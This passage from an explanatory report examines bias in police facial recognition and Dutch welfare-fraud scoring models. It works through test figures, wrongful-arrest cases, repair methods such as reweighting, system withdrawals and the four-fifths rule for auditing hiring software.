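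The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that the database was using. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and added their pictures to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were on file and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out of the database.

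Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. When the laboratory applied one, the results depended heavily on its level. The last five columns give the share of searches for people not on file that returned a false match.

| Threshold | True matches found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
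| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, almost all the false matches for Black volunteers were for women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the combined rate of 5.5% overstates the rate for men and understates it for women.

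Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software missed 81 true matches per 1,000, up from 10. Among volunteers who were on file, it missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of white volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers at 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these figures, since it removed more than 90% of the false matches seen at 0.8 and missed only 16 more true matches per 1,000.

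As with COMPAS, a higher threshold made false positives rarer for everyone but increased the ratio between the groups' rates. The false match rate for Black volunteers was about four times the white rate at 0.7, ten times at 0.75 and more than 100 times at 0.8. The exact ratio at 0.8 is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, which suggests that it comes from a single volunteer. The gap is still too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Black women's false match rate runs from about 5% to 15%.

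At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant, which under its definition makes the system equitable. That is a weak standard when the test included only 60 Black women. Their false match rate was 1.2%, compared with zero for white volunteers, and that difference could still be real.

The chance that a match is right also depends on how often suspects are on file. Suppose officers search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and 500 of them are on file. At the laboratory's rates, the software finds 497 of those and returns a wrong candidate for about 50 of the others. The right woman is on the list in 91% of the searches that return anyone. If only 100 are on file, the software finds 99 and returns a wrong candidate for about 89 of the other 900, so the figure falls to 53%. For white women with the same share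 on file, the figure would still be about 99%.

Police searches are probably less accurate than the test suggests. The national database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, and the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. At least one force has reportedly submitted photofit sketches, and Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, pointed out that recognition rates for such sketches are very poor.

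### Who bears a false match

A false match in a database search harms the person in the database who was wrongly matched, who may become a suspect because they look similar to the person in the crime-scene image. The person in the image is not harmed and may even benefit. Most wrong candidates have the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the image, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

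False matches depend on the mix of people police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7 if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people police arrest, and none were on file. About 13% of searches would return a false candidate. Black women would be 9% of the top candidates but were about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would be 27% and white men 29%, compared with 7% and 69% of arrests.

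With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have been 37% of the top candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does. These percentages are only illustrative, because the laboratory's database had equal numbers from each group and the national database does not.

### Why police reversed a higher threshold

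The Home Office published the test in December 2025, but police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that the software made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its documents.

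After the threshold was raised, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. At 25,000 searches a month, the drop would have meant about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match each month.

The forces had a legitimate concern, because a missed match can leave a crime unsolved and a dangerous person free. But the number of useful leads they lost cannot be worked out from the fall from 56% to 14%, because both figures include right and wrong candidates. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches. Most of the lost leads would therefore have been false if police images were as good as those in the test, but they are worse, and a poor image lowers the score of a true match too. To find out, forces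 would have needed to follow up a sample of the matches that scored between the two thresholds and count how many identified the right person. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe contain complaints about lost leads, but no such count.

The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the threshold in use. The Home Office said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances". The bias does depend on the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether police searches fall within those circumstances without knowing what the threshold is.

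Oversight bodies learned of the bias late. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, met regularly with the Home Office and police, but heard about the bias only in the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

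The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it planned to begin trialling in early 2026. It says independent tests found no statistically significant bias in the replacement. A buyer should still ask how many people from each group were in those tests, and whether the testers used the threshold that police will use.

### Live cameras in Essex

In live face recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes and compare their faces with a watchlist of people police want to find. A false match may lead officers to stop the wrong person. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after a false match, until he proved who he was.

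Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, and more likely to recognise men than women.

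A higher recognition rate for Black people can still be unfair. If two people are wanted for the same offence, the one the cameras recognise more easily because of ethnicity is more likely to be arrested. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told the reporters that this "warrants further investigation".

False matches were rare. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had been equally likely to get a false match, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. This suggests a disparity, but six errors are too few to estimate a rate for each group.

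The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology separately and also found that Black men were the most likely to be matched correctly and white men the least likely, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two studies' results are consistent. The laboratory's test may have been too small to detect a modest difference, or the gap may depend on the cameras' settings and location.

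The result also differs from that of the national database test, where the software found Black men least often at the strictest threshold. A police force therefore cannot assume that two products will have similar biases.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition cameras because of possible bias. The force said it had worked with the supplier to review the results and seek a software update, had then revised its procedures, and was confident it could resume. It gave no new error rates with that statement.

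### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The case that brought wrongful arrests to public attention began with the theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which matched it to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Officers arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

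Similar cases followed, and some earlier ones came to light. In each of these, there was evidence that could have raised doubts about the match before the arrest:

| Person | Place and year of arrest | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Was about 30 miles away, sending money |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Had tattooed arms, unlike the man in the video |
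| Randal Reid | Georgia, 2022 | Said he had never been to Louisiana, where the thefts took place |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the video |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, 2025 | Bank records placed her in Tennessee during a fraud in North Dakota |

Lipps, a grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail. Checking her bank records earlier could have spared her most of that time.

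In the newest court ruling, a federal judge decided that a detective can be sued for jailing Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lives in Nebraska. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to Uniting Now (2026), in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, the detective ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Osorio and a picture of another man from a Facebook profile. The lawsuit alleges that the two men looked very different apart from being Black and having facial hair, and that the detective chose Osorio without investigating further.

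Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, a defence that often protects American officials from lawsuits.

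The ruling makes it harder for an officer to treat a match as enough for an arrest and then blame the software, though it does not bind courts elsewhere. Osorio still has to prove the allegations against the detective, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

### How many people, and of what race

In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This is a minimum, because an arrest usually becomes known only if the case collapses, the person learns that police used face recognition, and someone makes the story public. A defendant who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never find out about the search. There is also no reliable count of face recognition searches by American police, so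 nobody can calculate how often they lead to a wrongful arrest.

When Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit in August 2023, six Americans were publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match, and all six were Black. Later cases include white people, but most people in the best-known cases are still Black.

Biased software is one possible reason. The laboratory's test shows that software can make more false matches for Black people, but the difference was much larger for women than for men, and most of the known American cases involve men. Police may also search more often for Black suspects, and Black people are overrepresented in arrest-photograph databases, so even software with equal error rates could produce more false matches among them. We can't separate these causes using a dozen or so cases that involve different products and databases, but the human check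 failed in all of them.

Britain has fewer documented cases. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. A few months later, Wilding and Booth reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective face-recognition software confused him with another man of south Asian heritage. The earlier absence of reports was therefore not good evidence that the checks were working, especially as nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

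### Why people fail to catch the errors

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review results before police take any further action. That protects people only if the officers can recognise a wrong match. This is unusually hard in a face search because the software picks the photographs most like the suspect from thousands or millions, so even a wrong candidate is likely to look right. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as highly against each other as two pictures of one person usually do. If only one twin were on file, a search for the other would probably return the innocent twin with a high score.

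A second officer who looks at the same two pictures adds little evidence, particularly after learning that the first officer and the software agree. A witness may add little too. If police put the software's candidate in a line-up, that person may resemble the culprit more than anyone else there does, and the witness may choose them for that reason. The contractor's identification of Williams depended on the same video and the same resemblance as the software's match, so it was not separate evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one.

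Good evidence for or against a match has to come from something other than the face. A phone's location, a bank record, a fingerprint or a tattoo can show that a candidate is the wrong person, however similar the faces look. Checking takes time, and an officer who already believes the match is correct may see no need for it.

Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not been enough. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence Police Department already had this policy when its detective arrested him. British police guidance already required manual checks when the problem with the national database became public, and the Home Office responded partly by having the police reissue that guidance.

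### What the British inspectors found

The Home Secretary also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which covers England and Wales, to examine how police use these searches. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones said that inspectors would look at whether anyone had been, or was likely to have been, wrongfully arrested.

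CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the main findings of the inspectorate's November 2026 report in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. Each of those searches may have listed an innocent person as a possible match.

The 74% is far above the 14% police recorded under the stricter threshold in 2024, and above the 56% they recorded before it. The figures may not count exactly the same searches, but they suggest that forces were still using a permissive setting more than a year after learning of the bias. A high match rate also doesn't show that the searches are accurate. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 produced only eight more true matches per 1,000 searches for people on file, but about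 300 more false ones per 1,000 searches for people not on file.

The inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without checking them sufficiently, and that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Officers did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to a risk of false matches.

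If officers do not record when a candidate turns out to be innocent, the force cannot count its false matches, compare them by ethnicity or use evidence to choose a threshold. The record of each search needs to include the probe image, the threshold, the candidates and their scores, the operator's decision, the other evidence and the eventual outcome. The force could then sample past records to measure how often matches at each score were correct with its own images and database.

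A police force that buys more accurate software will still need those records, because it has to find out how the product performs on the people in its own database. CaraComp cites research, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, on the best-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares extreme groups and does not show how rare the errors were.

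On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog could start by requiring each force to publish its match threshold and the number of wrong matches for each group.

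## Repairing or withdrawing a biased system: welfare-fraud scoring

An organisation that finds bias in a system it uses has to repair the system or stop using it. Some repairs are simple, such as changing the label in the care-management software or blocking the word "gorilla" in Google Photos. Welfare-fraud scoring is harder to repair, because the bias can come from dozens of inputs, from past investigations and from what officials do with a score. The Netherlands has three well-documented cases.

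### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess.

In April 2013 the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, began using a model to score new and changed claims for childcare and housing benefit. Each month officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

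The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that foreign nationality alone was never enough for the model to select someone. The minister also disclosed a second input linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own privacy assessment said was included to show how long someone had been in the country. Removing the citizenship question would therefore have left a proxy for it in the model. Officials reviewed about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019, a disproportionate number of whom were single, had low incomes or were not Dutch.

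The Dutch data-protection regulator ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The model used nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018, according to a parliamentary document (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The regulator also objected that the office still held records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it should have deleted in 2014. In May 2018 these records covered more than 1.4 million people (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator's report examines the two practices separately, though press accounts often merge them (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

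A high score delayed payment of a new claim until an official had reviewed it. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to the childcare bill was enough for the official to demand back everything the family had received. According to Amnesty International, repayments could reach tens of thousands of euros, and officials often refused to say what was wrong with a claim. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 were presumed to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they could not repay in instalments. The office also had an incentive to be harsh because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

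Some families lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered victims at least €30,000 each.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The model affected who was checked, while the law and officials determined how much a check could harm a family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model selects 4% of foreign applicants and 2% of Dutch ones, and that officials impose ruinous repayments on a tenth of the people they check. Those repayments would ruin 40 in every 10,000 foreign applicants and 20 in every 10,000 Dutch ones. If the model instead selected 3% of each group, the disparity would disappear, but 30 in every 10,000 applicants from both groups would still face ruinous repayments, which only fairer rules could prevent.

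The benefits office later studied what happened to the people the model had selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, published in December 2024, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people, and that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. That does not show that the model was accurate, because the rules were so strict that a trivial mistake could be enough to lose some or all of the benefit.

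About 5,500 of those 80,000 people are officially recognised victims of the scandal. The total number of victims is uncertain, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. If that figure is right, the model selected at most about one victim in six. It may have influenced some other cases indirectly, because the office also passed risk scores to its fraud investigators, which the government had earlier denied.

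The office then compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly. When childcare claimants did not fully answer a request for evidence, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of 197 others. In the rest, they cut or stopped the benefit without a reminder. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports this comparison, which the office carried out itself and two outside professors checked. The comparison claims also came from people the office considered high-risk, and those for housing benefit were unsuitable. The study is therefore good evidence that harsh treatment extended well beyond the claims selected by the model, but it does not show that selection was harmless.

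### What journalists found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year, sometimes by searching their homes. The city later gave journalists the model itself, which few governments have done. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they tested it.

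The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The journalists first compared the scores of existing groups, such as parents and non-parents. They then copied the records and changed only one characteristic in each copy, as testers of language models do when they change only the name on a résumé.

Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the highest-scoring tenth as in the records overall. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other inputs that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships.

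When everyone's sex input was changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. When all the language inputs were changed together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get one as people with good Dutch. The effects also added up, so that a migrant mother with several high-risk characteristics was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man with the opposite ones.

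The training data explain some of this. Only 52 of the records were for people under 27, when there should have been about 880, even though age was the model's most important input. Some past investigations had begun with anonymous tips or with campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the fraud labels depended partly on whom the city had chosen to investigate.

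Braun and colleagues did not have those labels, so they could not calculate error rates. A higher flag rate for parents could in principle reflect more violations among them. But the city's own evaluation also found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found some violation in about 21% of cases, so checks guided by the model would find one in about 32% of cases.

Rotterdam had written code to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city says that other internal tests revealed bias, that it changed the inputs four times, and that it withdrew the model because it could not remove the bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the 2021 pause to government-backed auditors, who warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Both the city's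 failure to remove the bias and the auditors' findings could have contributed.

### Repair before, during and after training

Developers can also repair a biased system without deleting or swapping inputs. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) sorts these other methods by when developers apply them.

Before training, developers can change the data by giving some records more weight, adding or removing examples, correcting labels, or transforming the inputs so they reveal less about group membership.

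Developers can penalise a model during training for treating groups differently. Suppose one version of a model gets 10% of cases wrong and has a gap of 20 percentage points between groups, while another gets 12% wrong and has a gap of 5 points. If the developer adds a tenth of the gap to the error rate, the first version has the lower score and wins, with 12 against 12.5. If the developer adds a fifth of the gap, the second version wins, with 13 against 14. The size of the penalty depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up for a smaller gap, which no formula can decide.

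After training, developers can adjust a model's output without changing the model, for example by using a different threshold for each group. This works even for a purchased product that only the vendor can retrain. Some software reverses decisions at random until the groups have equal rates. In welfare, that could mean investigating someone who was picked at random, which would be hard to justify to that person.

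Das and colleagues examined 204 public software projects that used fairness tools and found that repairs were most often made during training. They also read discussions among the tools' users and developers, many of whom did not know what fairness meant for their own application or how to check whether a repair had worked.

### Reweighting, step by step

Amsterdam chose reweighting, a repair made before training. Suppose a city has 1,000 records of past welfare claims, each labelled by whether a caseworker flagged it. Group A has 400 records, of which 200 are flagged (50%), and group B has 600, of which 100 are flagged (17%). A model trained on these records will tend to give group A higher scores, even if only through proxies for group membership.

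The weight of each record depends on its group and label:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Here 40% of the records are from group A and 30% of all records are flagged, so flagged records from group A would make up 12% of the total if the two were unrelated. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

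| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 200 | 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.6 | 120 |
| Group A, not flagged | 200 | 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 1.4 | 280 |
| Group B, flagged | 100 | 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.8 | 180 |
| Group B, not flagged | 500 | 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.84 | 420 |

The weighted flag rate is now 120 out of 400 in group A and 180 out of 600 in group B, which is 30% in both. No label has changed, but in training a mistake on a flagged record from group B counts three times as much as a mistake on one from group A.

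Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions, because the groups may still differ in other inputs. The method also removes the whole difference between 50% and 17% from the weighted data. That makes sense if caseworkers were prejudiced, but if group A did make more errors, the model will underestimate its risk.

Weighting can also leave gaps within a group. Suppose group A consists of 200 women, 150 of them flagged, and 200 men, 50 of them flagged. After weighting, the flag rate for group A as a whole is 30%, but it is 56% for women and 12.5% for men.

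### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. The model was meant to replace the first review of a welfare application, in which caseworkers decide whether to send it to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher proportion of the cases it investigated.

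The city put extensive safeguards in place. The model used only 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcode. Staff could see how each input affected a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the claim. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to trust the model too much.

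The consultancy Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers approved of the system, but the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, called on the city to stop. It argued in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council's criticism had already led the city to drop age and several other inputs.

Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

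| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap in the false positive rate was much larger, at about 70%. The city's measure can hide a serious problem in a group where most applications have errors. If 90 of 100 people need investigating and the model flags the other 10 as well, it has wrongly flagged only 10% of the group, but 100% of the people who did not need investigating.

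The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the repaired model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and it was again biased, this time in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register lists it as April to July.

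| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more | Wrongly flagged women more |
| Original model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more | Wrongly flagged men 14% more |
| Repaired model, before the pilot | Almost no gap | Still wrongly flagged men more |
| Repaired model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more | Wrongly flagged women 22% more |

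The 22% gap between women and men could be due to chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women, chance would be a reasonable explanation for wrongful-flag rates of 12.2% for women and 10% for men, but not for rates of 36.6% and 30%. Officials also had to judge whether each flag was wrong, and the city admitted that staff could disagree about which applications deserved investigation.

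The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding those that needed investigation. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear how direct this comparison was.

The project manager wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

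The decision to stop the model was reasonable, because the city had promised fewer and fairer investigations and got neither. But applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on this human bias and then postponed it several times.

### Why a repair can fail in use

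The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data. More than half of Amsterdam's training records were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigation, it makes 350 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 49 correct flags and about 232 wrong ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

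Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags but not the reversed bias. Nobody has established what caused the reversal, but the correction may have become too strong. Weights based on old investigations lower one group's scores by a certain amount, which is too much if new applicants from that group already look less risky. The city had also judged the repair on old applications, and a repair that works on the data that exposed a problem may work less well on new data. A safer next step would have been to score several months of new applications without acting on the results.

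A repair can also harm groups that nobody has tested for bias. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than others, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city did not know this because it had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that the repaired model might still treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

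Better inputs can shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it compares bias to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one gap always increases another.

A gap can also close because some people are treated worse and nobody is treated better. Suppose a model flags 10% of innocent people in one group and 20% in another, with 1,000 innocent people in each. Lowering the threshold for the first group until its rate is also 20% closes the gap, but raises the number of innocent people under investigation from 300 to 400. Blurring the scores can have a similar effect, as Corbett-Davies and Goel showed with the COMPAS data. Anyone who reports that a repair has closed a gap should therefore give each group's error rate before and after the repair, as well as the difference.

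Most of these repairs require data that organisations try not to use. Amsterdam left nationality out of the model's inputs, but needed it to calculate the weights and test the results. Separate thresholds would require knowing each applicant's group when making the decision, which is much closer to what the regulator condemned in the childcare model. Checking for bias against parents, or migrant women, requires even more personal data.

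Privacy rules also make outside checks harder. Amsterdam could not give journalists individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent back totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the original results. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but they could not check the figures themselves.

### When organisations withdraw a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 campaigns against systems that critics considered harmful, including chatbots, benefit calculators and police software. Owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of the systems by the end of 2023.

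The paper describes six overlapping stages that can lead to a system's abandonment. Someone discovers the system or its harm, critics gather evidence, they publicise it, and the owner responds. The owner or an authority then decides whether to repair or abandon the system, and people deal with the consequences. Owners chose to abandon most of the systems that were dropped. The paper's *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* records an owner's decision in 15 cases and a court's in six, with some cases involving both.

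Systems were withdrawn much sooner when the people affected could see them. All four chatbots in the database went offline within a month of the first criticism. An algorithm that worked out of sight, cutting home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas, ran from 2016 until a court stopped it in 2018, and a similar one in Idaho ran from 2011 to 2016. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

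Publicity often came shortly before a withdrawal. Oregon had used a tool for screening reports of child abuse for years, but dropped it within weeks of an Associated Press story about racial bias in such systems. However, the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so press coverage probably appears more important in their sample than it is in general. The systems' owners rarely explained their decisions, and some may have acted for financial reasons.

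In its account of the Netherlands, the paper mistakenly attributes the effects of the childcare scandal to SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped on privacy grounds. The benefits office's managers, not a court, stopped the childcare model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data-protection law.

Of the three Dutch welfare models, the childcare model ran for more than six years and Rotterdam's for about four. Amsterdam stopped using its model after a few months of live use, largely because it had decided in advance what to measure and published enough for others to check. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to go further and end large-scale data profiling for detecting fraud and crime (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

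When a city withdraws a system by cancelling the contract, the vendor can keep selling the same software elsewhere, as PredPol did under a new name. Withdrawal can also leave an organisation without a working process. After courts in the United States rejected benefit algorithms, officials had to hurry to find another way of allocating care. An organisation should plan for withdrawal before it launches a system, and should measure the errors of the staff or rules that would take over.

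Withdrawing a system also does not undo its past decisions. In most of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, the system's owner never reconsidered them. Britain was an exception in 2020, when exam boards replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments after students protested. The Dutch benefits office could not do the same for everyone its model had selected. It concluded in 2022 that it could no longer reconstruct the selections, so it cannot tell a family whether the model selected it because of its nationality.

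## Auditing hiring systems in use

Regular checks of a system's decisions can expose a disparity before it has affected people for years, if the organisation keeps the necessary records. Employers are well placed to check hiring software because they know which real applicants it recommended, whereas the résumé tests on chatbots had to use made-up ones. In the United States, official guidance also sets out which comparison to make.

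### The four-fifths rule

The guidance dates from 1978, and one of its main users is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws. The first step is to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The second is to compare it with the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

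Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the line. With so few applicants, though, the gap could be due to chance. A common way to check is a z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the highest group selection rate, s₂ is the selection rate of the group compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the two groups' numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, p is 0.44 and z is 1.71, which is below 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so the employer cannot rule out chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, z would be 5.4.

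When many people apply, even a small gap in selection rates can be statistically significant. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 50% of the men and 48% of the women are selected, the gap is significant but the ratio of the two rates is 0.96. Careful testers therefore report adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant.

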